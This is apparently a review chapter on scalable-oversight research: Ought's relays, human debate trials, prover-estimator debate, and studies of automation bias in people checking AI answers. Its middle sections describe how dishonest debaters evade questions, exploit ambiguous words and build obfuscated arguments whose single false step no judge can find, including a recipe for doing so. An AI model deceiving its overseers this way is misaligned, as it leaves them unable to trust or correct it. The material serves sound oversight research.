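Short tasks may keep judges fresh, but they are useful only if people can make progress in a few minutes on a problem they have never seen. In autumn 2018, Ought ran a relay to test whether they could. A programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to a stranger, who also had ten minutes.

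The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 problems, and they solved four of the problems.

One of these programmers working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 47 hours would have been enough for at least 31 problems. But the trial had no comparison group working alone, and Ought points out that some players could not have solved these puzzles by themselves. Fifteen of the problems also received at most four attempts, or 40 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person either. The relay was probably much less efficient than working alone, but the trial does not show by how much.

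Players lost a lot of time reading. One sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the whole ten minutes reading it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that could be done without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Players also inherited mistakes. In the longest relay, which had 41 players, an error in one line of code survived to the end. The players may not have had time to both understand the program and check it. That would differ from an information cascade, where people trust earlier mistakes because those mistakes look like good evidence.

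Nobody was responsible for the overall plan. Ought concluded that a group does well only if players make small contributions and leave the next person in a better position, instead of trying to get as far as they can themselves. Players usually needed several attempts to learn this. Delphi panellists and jurors don't have this problem, because each works on the whole question from start to finish.

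### Reading questions split into a tree

Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions that were closer to an amplification tree. Each had seven to ten participants, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each participant saw one question or subquestion at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could write subquestions for others to answer.

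Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the time limit made people frantic and that it would be better to limit how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", people with all the background information who answered the least interesting subquestions directly. This saved time, but a session with oracles cannot show that a complete tree of people with limited information would work.

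The reading passages were short, so these sessions did not test the case Ought had singled out as hard, a problem from the middle of a textbook. The relay came closer, because players had to rebuild an understanding that earlier players had already reached. Ought wrote that splitting up questions seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and that its trials had probably not reached the most difficult part. It had always expected automation to replace some of the human work, and it later turned to language models, which can answer subquestions far more cheaply than people can.

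Defenders of iterated amplification argue that it could work even if no small group of people ever solves a hard textbook problem this way, because a real tree could be far larger, reuse earlier answers and hand much of the work to models. They add that Ought chose ambitious tasks because success would have been strong evidence for the approach, though failure would not have ruled it out. That is a fair defence of the trials, but it means that trials of this size can provide evidence for the approach and hardly any against it.

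### Evasive debaters and ambiguous words

A team at OpenAI ran human trials of debate in 2019. In each, an honest debater argued for the correct answer, a dishonest debater argued for a wrong one, and a judge with less expertise had to choose. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they settled on short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

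The OpenAI team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. It set this target, instead of comparing debate with another method, because honest debaters should have a clear and systematic advantage if debate works. The early debates missed the target even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

In these early debates, debaters wrote whatever they liked in short messages. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. RAND had designed Delphi partly to prevent people from controlling a conversation in this way.

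The team responded with a stricter format. In each round, both debaters support their answer with two to four short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This format keeps debaters from changing the subject, but they can still shift the meaning of a word.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each claim is true if "between" includes both ends, but then both claims count 5. If the honest debater challenges the second claim, the dishonest one can reply that that range includes 5. If the honest debater instead objects that the ranges overlap, the dishonest one can reply that the second range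 starts after 5.

An honest debater could easily explain this trick, but the physics debates contained harder versions. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice and the air inside it. With only 250 characters, the honest debater could not reliably explain the difference to a judge who was still learning what displacement meant.

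Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the answer. The copy does not know which claim has since come under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. In the primes example, it has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it says no, the second claim is false, and if it says yes, the two claims do not add up to five primes. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

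Nobody can copy a human debater, so if a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the two went back to the point where the ambiguous words first appeared and replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith from both sides. In another, untested version, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate would answer. Cross-examination seemed to help in several examples, but that is thin evidence that it works in general.

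Expert panels can clear up ambiguous wording by discussing it, because everyone wants to understand the question, but cross-examination has to work even when one participant wants the wording to stay ambiguous.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that one problem remained after all these changes. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with an error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows the conclusion is false. They called this an obfuscated argument.

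Suppose a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with a 100-step argument in which only one step is false. Both debaters know for other reasons that the answer is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. An honest expert asked about any one step can only say that it is 99% likely to be sound. The honest debater has to challenge one step and has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge checks a correct step and the dishonest debater wins.

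The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a correct answer may need one too. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the judge starts out thinking it is equally likely to have one false step or none. After checking 50 steps and finding no errors, the judge should still see a one-in-three chance that the argument is wrong. Bringing this down to 5% would require checking 95 steps, which is the kind of work debate is supposed to save the judge.

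A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error, as in a debate over whether a huge number is prime. Standard tests quickly show that such a number is not prime, but they do not identify its factors. A dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also find the factors. For some numbers, this is so difficult that encryption relies on the difficulty. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the test.

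They also describe a general recipe for defending a false claim. The debater picks another statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, the claim follows. Exactly one of these assertions is wrong. If A is true, it is the second. If A is false, it is the first, because in logic an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement, which gives four assertions with one error among them, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and each has less than a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

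Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Barnes had already run into the problem without following any recipe, while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes knew that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, suggested that they would differ. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

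Honest arguments turned out to look much the same. Two of them already had about 30 steps each when the team had written out less than half of the argument. The debaters' probabilities for the final steps never differed by more than about 96% against 100%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. This is a lot to ask of a layperson, since most of the experts in the studies Colson and Cooke examined could not reliably judge what they were 90% sure of.

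This evidence comes from a small group who were looking for weaknesses in debate. They did not systematically show the transcripts to other experts, who might have found the errors. But the logical recipe depends only on whether debaters can find enough suitable statements in a real subject, not on who the debaters were.

Obfuscated arguments have no close counterpart in panels or juries. They can defeat a single judge and an honest expert who already knows the answer, whereas the doctrinal paradox arises only when several judges disagree. A juror who distrusts a long argument can vote against its conclusion, but the judge of a structured debate has to rule on one small part of it. A dishonest debater can also design an argument so that nobody will find its mistakes, while ordinary mistakes are not deliberately hidden.

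The same thing can happen in iterated amplification without debate. Someone can split a question into subquestions that look reasonable but that the model cannot answer, and nobody can tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without examining all of it. The theory behind debate obscured this difficulty by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the false step.

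### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the honest side does not have to find the error. It gives the two AI systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
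3. The prover picks a subclaim and predicts whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the next question. The process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and loses points for wrong predictions. In each round, the protocol also checks whether the estimator's new probabilities fit the previous ones.

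In the 100-step example, an honest estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be false. Every step then has a 99% chance of being true, although the argument as a whole has no chance of being right. Suppose the prover picks a step at random and predicts that 99% is too low. The prover gains 0.01 points if the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 points if it is false. The average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99, or zero, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

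A dishonest estimator can also turn this defence against an honest prover. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the estimator gives the same probabilities. The estimator is completely wrong about the argument but only 0.01 off on each step, so the prover earns very little for exposing the lie. To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion.

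Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, s. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most an s × ε chance of changing. When a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, s is 10, because ten 1% chances of error can add up to a 10% chance. When ten drug trials have all succeeded and the conclusion is only that most of them did, s is 2, because five results would have to be wrong before the conclusion failed. For an argument with d levels, developers need roughly s to the power of d debates to get a useful training signal. With three levels, they need about 1,000 debates if s is 10 and about eight if s is 2.

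If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even if the answer is true. Instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't help a dishonest prover. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments because every step has to hold, but developers could ask for computer-checked proofs instead.

Stable arguments exist when a claim rests on enough independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that someone must then know that the evidence is independent, and they ask whether a human judge could tell. The justices in Fulminante's case could not agree on whether two confessions were independent. Judges who share a bias are also a problem, because the protocol relies on human judgment in its last round. Irving wrote in the discussion of the proposal that systematic human error can make the scheme unsafe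 before the rules of the debate matter.

The mathematical guarantee requires the prover to split each claim into only a few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. The proof shows that the estimator has a good strategy, but its procedure for constructing that strategy needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

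Brown-Cohen and colleagues support the protocol with proofs and leave practical experiments to future work. Irving wrote in 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute hoped to arrange more debate trials with people. Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the proofs but did not think they should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. One reason was that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. But Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in OpenAI's trials had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent evidence.

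### Human judges since 2023

Later trials had better results. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short, verified quotations from the story.

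The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. They assigned the expert the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies.

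The most common reason judges got a consultancy wrong was that they failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant (52% of these cases). As in a hidden profile, the decisive fact never came up. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to raise it, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. In a third of these debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond.

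The p-value assumes that the debates were independent, but the same people took part repeatedly, and six of the 19 were on the research team. Michael and colleagues also started the consultancies several months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of participants.

The comparison also depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. Dishonest consultants fooled judges in 40% of cases, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. If consultants argued for the correct answer nine times out of ten and judges behaved the same way, judges would be right about 85% of the time, or about as often as in the debates. The trial shows that an opponent helps when the expert is often dishonest, but it shows less about whether one helps when the expert is an AI system that is usually right.

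It also provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because the debaters could read the whole story and look for the passage that exposed a false claim. Irving wrote in 2025 that debate trials since the original proposal had been too small, or too limited in other ways, to detect the problem.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had strong opinions. Their 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, assessed whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultants. The table shows how often judges were right in both trials.

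| Trial | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, human experts | 84% | 74% |
| Story questions, GPT-4 as expert | 78% | 80% |
| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views | 71% | 56% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges | 69% | 64% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows are not statistically significant. Michael and colleagues think debate made no difference with GPT-4 partly because the model argued poorly for wrong answers, so it often failed to fool judges when it was the consultant. If so, debate should become more useful as models become more persuasive.

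In the COVID-19 trial, judges were right 63% of the time before the debates and 70% afterwards. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and about half of those judges changed their minds. They gave in to a single AI system, whereas jurors who give in usually face a majority. Judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancies, though less so after debates.

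A trial from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions requiring expert knowledge of ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges were right 41% of the time before the debates and 58% afterwards, a significant improvement. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 51% to 58%, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

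None of these averages reaches the 90% that OpenAI's team aimed for in 2019, although the questions were different and some of the story questions had faulty answers. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5% on the story questions. Barnes argued in 2025 that researchers should require debate to be very reliable with well-trained judges, instead of asking whether it beats another method by a statistically significant margin. In the story trial, the better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged. Some of them were probably lucky, since each judged only a few debates, but the result is a reason to test whether selecting and training judges would help.

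## Anchoring on an AI's answer: a study of 106 fact-checkers

A debate judge knows that one of the two sides is wrong, but most people who check an AI system's work see a single answer and have reason to think it is probably right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares these people to the judges in consultancy trials, except that nobody has told the AI system which side to argue.

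In open consultancy, the AI system chooses its own answer and argues for it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. This is a demanding baseline for other oversight methods because a judge who accepts everything is right as often as the AI system, compared with only half the time in ordinary consultancy. Roger's original 2024 version would be even harder to beat because developers would also train the model to convince its evaluators.

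In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could improve on this baseline given time, internet access and some help from the model itself.

### Twenty minutes of research

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants went through three steps for each question:

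1. They gave a probability for each answer before seeing any AI output.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then gave a new probability.
3. They searched online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final probability.

The instructions described the AI as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). A random half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one Lojban example, the two possible translations differed by one word, and GPT-4 suggested looking up both versions of that word.

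Participants with the research questions answered correctly 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI output, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with six for participants who had the research questions and four for those who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who always followed the AI would score 75%, so the narrow spread in the main groups suggests that many participants usually followed it. If so, they tended to be wrong on the same 12 questions, and pooling their answers would correct few of the mistakes. The group of ten was small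 and not randomly assigned, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Why confidence rose

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, which is reasonable when a source is right three times out of four. Their confidence rose further after their online research, even when the answer was wrong.

Their written explanations suggest why. Many searched for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing and counted that as support. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another could not work out a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

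Finding nothing against an answer is stronger evidence for it when the research was more likely to expose an error. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right. Their research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and would never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. If their research would expose 90% of wrong answers, it should rise to 97%.

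A careful person can therefore become more confident in a particular wrong answer, but their average confidence across all the wrong answers should not rise. In the first example, the search exposes 30% of the wrong answers, and confidence in those falls to zero. Confidence in the other 70% rises from 75% to 81%, so the average falls from 75% to 57%. In the experiment, however, average confidence in the wrong answers rose.

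Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it is not. Both are hard to distinguish from anchoring here because participants saw the AI's answer before starting their research.

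Misleading sources could also explain part of the rise. GPT-4 had probably learned from the same kinds of web pages that participants were searching, so such pages may have misled both. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had only 12 wrong answers and no randomly assigned group that did its research before seeing the AI's answer.

Participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Among those without the research questions, the odds they gave to the AI's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when the answer was right as when it was wrong. The research questions weakened this ability by making participants less confident in right answers without making them less confident in wrong ones.

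The model that had given the wrong answers also chose the research questions, and many of these were poor. Subject experts reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged only 39% likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had labelled high priority. Each set of six contained at least one useful question, but participants had to find it among others that could use up most of their 20 minutes.

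The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that the study changed partway through. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did significantly worse than those without, at 72% against 74%. The researchers then offered the remaining 39 participants $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions, and the difference disappeared. They did not randomly assign these changes, so it is unclear whether the money helped. Even with the bonus, participants became more confident in wrong answers after research.

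### Knowing when to defer

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable model while they answered MMLU exam questions or QuALITY questions about long stories. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
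|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Each row is based on only four people. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group, who did far better than the others without help. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do when supervising an AI system on questions that people cannot answer.

Bowman and colleagues thought that participants benefited from cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. Longer conversations were also associated with wrong answers in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they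 knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

People also tend to talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. The reanalysis therefore shows that the gains could have come from something other than careful checking, but it does not show that checking was useless.

A rough calculation suggests deferring could account for the whole gain on MMLU. The questions have four options, so someone who scores 57% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest must know about 43%. If that person defers on the remaining 57% of questions to a model that is right 66% of the time, they will score about 80%, more than the 75% participants achieved. This assumes the model is equally accurate on the questions people do not know, which probably overstates its accuracy on them.

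The gain from this strategy equals the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. In the example, that is 43% of 34%, or about 15 percentage points. If the model were wrong on only 5% of questions, the gain would be about two points. It would probably be even smaller, because a better model is likely to get most of the questions right that ordinary people can answer. Its remaining mistakes would then be mostly on questions where the person defers, so nobody would catch them.

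This strategy is less likely to explain the QuALITY results, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Some participants in that study asked the model for quotations and checked them against the story, which is closer to real oversight.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer. Before getting any help, the 192 participants were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each person then discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which alone got three of them right. After these conversations, participants were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who first read arguments that the model had written for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

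Reading both arguments did not significantly increase how much people gained from the conversation overall, but it made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs a new test.

In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model had first given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer to the right one. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining facts from different lines of questioning, or both. Looking for contradictions would not expose a model that is consistently wrong.

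### Evidence without a verdict

Researchers at Google DeepMind have looked for ways for AI to help human raters without making them trust it too much. In a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers explained that an AI assistant can raise raters' average accuracy and still make them less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. Developers therefore need to measure raters' accuracy separately for cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong.

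*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI fact-checker correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 88% of the time, compared with 75% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, less often than the raters.

The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. On those 280 sentences, search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw this evidence did no worse than unassisted raters (64% against 62%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong, even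 though the instructions warned them several times that the AI could be mistaken.

Another group saw a case for each verdict, as in a one-round debate. These raters did not rely too much on the AI, but they did not benefit from it either. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored much of it.

The best system used the AI's judgment on sentences where the AI was confident and a majority vote of raters who saw evidence on the other 280. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Practice may explain some of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, with a verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

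This system cannot catch mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of those errors were in sentences that no person checked. These 125 or so errors make up roughly three-quarters of those that remained in the final results.

### Experts and newer models

Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to simple aids, two-choice questions and judges without expert knowledge. The models dated from 2023, and the experiments did not test multi-round debate. Experts might be better at recognising a wrong answer, but they can be misled too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms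 rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A rate measured in one experiment therefore may not apply to other kinds of work.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that in the October 2026 debate trial, people who questioned a single adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 49% afterwards. This was ordinary consultancy, though, so the result may not apply to a modern model that is usually right.

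Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. The Google DeepMind study comes close to being one. Raters who saw only evidence were significantly more accurate than those who saw a verdict with a confidence score, but only on sentences where the AI's confidence was low.

Replacing the human judges with AI models might not help. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues found confirmation bias in language models too (*Failing to Falsify*, 2026).

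### Judging first and hiding the answer

Recchia and colleagues asked participants for their own judgment before showing them the AI's, which is an obvious remedy for anchoring. Participants still became more confident in wrong answers, but their first judgments were often little more than guesses, so they had no strong reason to doubt the AI.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it matters if people consult an AI before or after forming their own opinion. The participants were 70 doctors, who knew enough to form a real first opinion, and they worked on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who first wrote their own assessment scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion, and the AI alone scored 87% (the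 paper's abstract gives 90%). *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews this trial and two earlier ones, and doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone in any of the three.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI also seemed to anchor on the doctors' answers. It was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's assessment, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A person's opinion and an AI's are independent only if each reaches an answer before seeing the other's.

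A stricter version would have people finish their research before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose a person is right 73% of the time and the AI 75%, as in Recchia and colleagues' study. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 61.5% of two-choice questions, and their shared answer will be right 89% of the time. Disagreement would show which questions need more work. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the person has already seen the AI's answer, because the person may have followed it. Agreement is also weaker evidence if both rely on the same misleading web page, even when they work separately.

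Recording people's first judgments helps measure the bias even if it does not reduce it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes measuring automation bias by counting how often a wrong AI output makes someone abandon a correct first judgment. Developers could use this measure to compare ways of presenting the same answer.

If the AI is right 75% of the time, hiding which answer it favours will usually make judges who know little about the subject less accurate. Showing them its choice makes sense if the aim is to get the best answer today, but if the aim is to find out when the AI is wrong, judges need to reach a view without it. A developer could do both by collecting the judges' views first and then combining them with the AI's answer.

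Judges may also guess what the AI would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The evaluator knows that the model is usually competent, and the evaluator may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. Hiding the model's answer would not remove either influence. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on judges who have already seen the model's answer, to find out whether the methods still work when people start out inclined to believe it.

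## Which failures carry over to amplification schemes

A failure seen in human deliberation will recur in an amplification scheme only if the scheme recreates the conditions that caused it. Designers can remove some of these conditions, for example by not telling judges who disagrees with them. Others, such as giving each person only part of the information, are part of the method.

| Failure | Condition that produced it | Does an amplification scheme meet it? | Likely remedy | Strength of evidence |
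|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Judges see other answers before settling on their own | Not if judges work alone, but shared subanswers have a similar effect | Collect first answers separately and pass evidence on with them | Strong for people and for language models |
| Group polarization | People who lean the same way discuss a question | Only if judges confer | Vote without discussion | Strong that views shift, weak that they get worse |
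| Inconsistent majorities | A group votes separately on linked questions | Yes, if several judges vote on each subquestion | Put some combined questions to the judges as well | Mathematical proof, but frequency unknown |
| Distorted pooling | Analysts combine linked quantities as if they were independent | Yes, when someone combines uncertain subanswers | Ask directly for the quantity that matters | One well-documented case |
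| Lost information | Each person sees only part of the facts | Yes, by design | Larger workspaces and better notes | Strong for group discussion, weak for relays |
| Tiredness | One person judges for a long time | Not with short shifts or model judges | Rest and rotation | Good for watching for signals, weak for repeated decisions |
| Missed rare errors | Judges expect nearly everything to be correct | Yes, and more so as AI improves | Planted errors with feedback | Strong for images, untested for written answers |
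| Anchoring | Judges see an answer before forming a view | Yes, when a judge reads an AI's subanswer | Judge first, or show evidence without a verdict | Moderate |
| Shared blind spots | Judges rely on the same assumptions and get little feedback | Yes, on questions that nobody can check | Test questions with known answers | Moderate |
| Hidden errors | Someone gains from an error that nobody can locate | Yes, when training rewards persuasion | Protocols that do not require finding the error | Logical argument and small trials |

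### Separate judges, shared material

A judge in a separate workspace avoids most of the pressure that jurors face, because there is no majority to give in to and nobody dominates the discussion. Polarization should also be rare, because it requires people to learn each other's views or arguments. But isolating the judges doesn't make their answers independent.

If a scheme reuses earlier answers, as Ought proposed, the person combining three branches may see that they agree without knowing that all three relied on the same stored answer.

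A shared assistant has the same effect. Suppose five judges are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, independently of one another. Their majority is wrong on about 6%. Now suppose they all always follow the same AI assistant, which is wrong on 10% of questions. Each judge makes half as many mistakes, but the majority's error rate rises to 10%. A developer who measured only individual accuracy would count the assistant as an improvement.

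Developers can limit this by recording where each answer came from and having some branches work out important subanswers from scratch. Both measures reduce the labour saved by sharing answers.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed using redundancy to make amplification more reliable, a method he called reliability amplification. A tree that depends on ten assistants, each with an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, has nearly a 10% chance of containing a bad answer. If developers repeat the amplification cycle without correcting such errors, the risk soon becomes large.

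In his version, three AI agents talk and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of being bad, at least two of the three will be bad about 0.03% of the time, and exactly one will be bad about 3% of the time. If the system chose at random among all three proposals when one agent was bad, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time. That gives a failure rate of about 1%, no better than a single agent's. The method therefore helps only if good agents can recognise good proposals more often than chance.

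Open-ended tasks make this harder. If there are many good answers, agents who favour different ones may fail to agree. In a task with several steps, the first choice commits the group to one agent's plan, and the others may be unable to continue it if that agent fails later. A bad agent that is much more capable than the others may propose something whose flaw they can't see. Arguing also takes time away from the task, so Christiano expected some loss of ability in exchange for reliability. His agents talk before they propose anything, whereas a Delphi organiser would have them write their proposals first.

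The method also needs the agents to fail on different questions. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and all err on the same questions, their majority is wrong 20% of the time too. Nearly the same thing can happen even if they never influence one another. Suppose each judge is wrong 90% of the time on the hardest fifth of questions and 2.5% of the time on the rest, with independent mistakes on any given question. Each is still wrong 20% of the time overall, and the majority is wrong 19.8% of the time. Voting removes nearly all the errors on the easy questions but raises the error rate on the hard ones from 90% to about 99%.

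Christiano assumed in his analysis that each agent has only a small chance of being bad, whatever the question. He treated questions on which an agent reliably fails as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

### Failures from dividing the question

Inconsistent majorities arise when several judges vote on linked questions, and List and Pettit's theorem shows that no simple change to the voting rule can always prevent them. Developers use amplification schemes for questions that no single judge can answer, so they can't rely on checking for inconsistency by asking some of the judges the whole question. This check is more practical near the bottom of the tree, where one person may be able to judge two or three leaf questions together. Nobody has measured how often real trees would produce such conflicts.

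Distorted pooling can occur even when one person does all the combining. Livermore's analysts inflated the earthquake hazard by treating two linked quantities as unrelated, and a judge who combines five subanswers can make the same mistake if all five depend on one assumption. The historical evidence comes from a single dispute, but the arithmetic applies generally, so this failure is likely wherever subanswers are uncertain.

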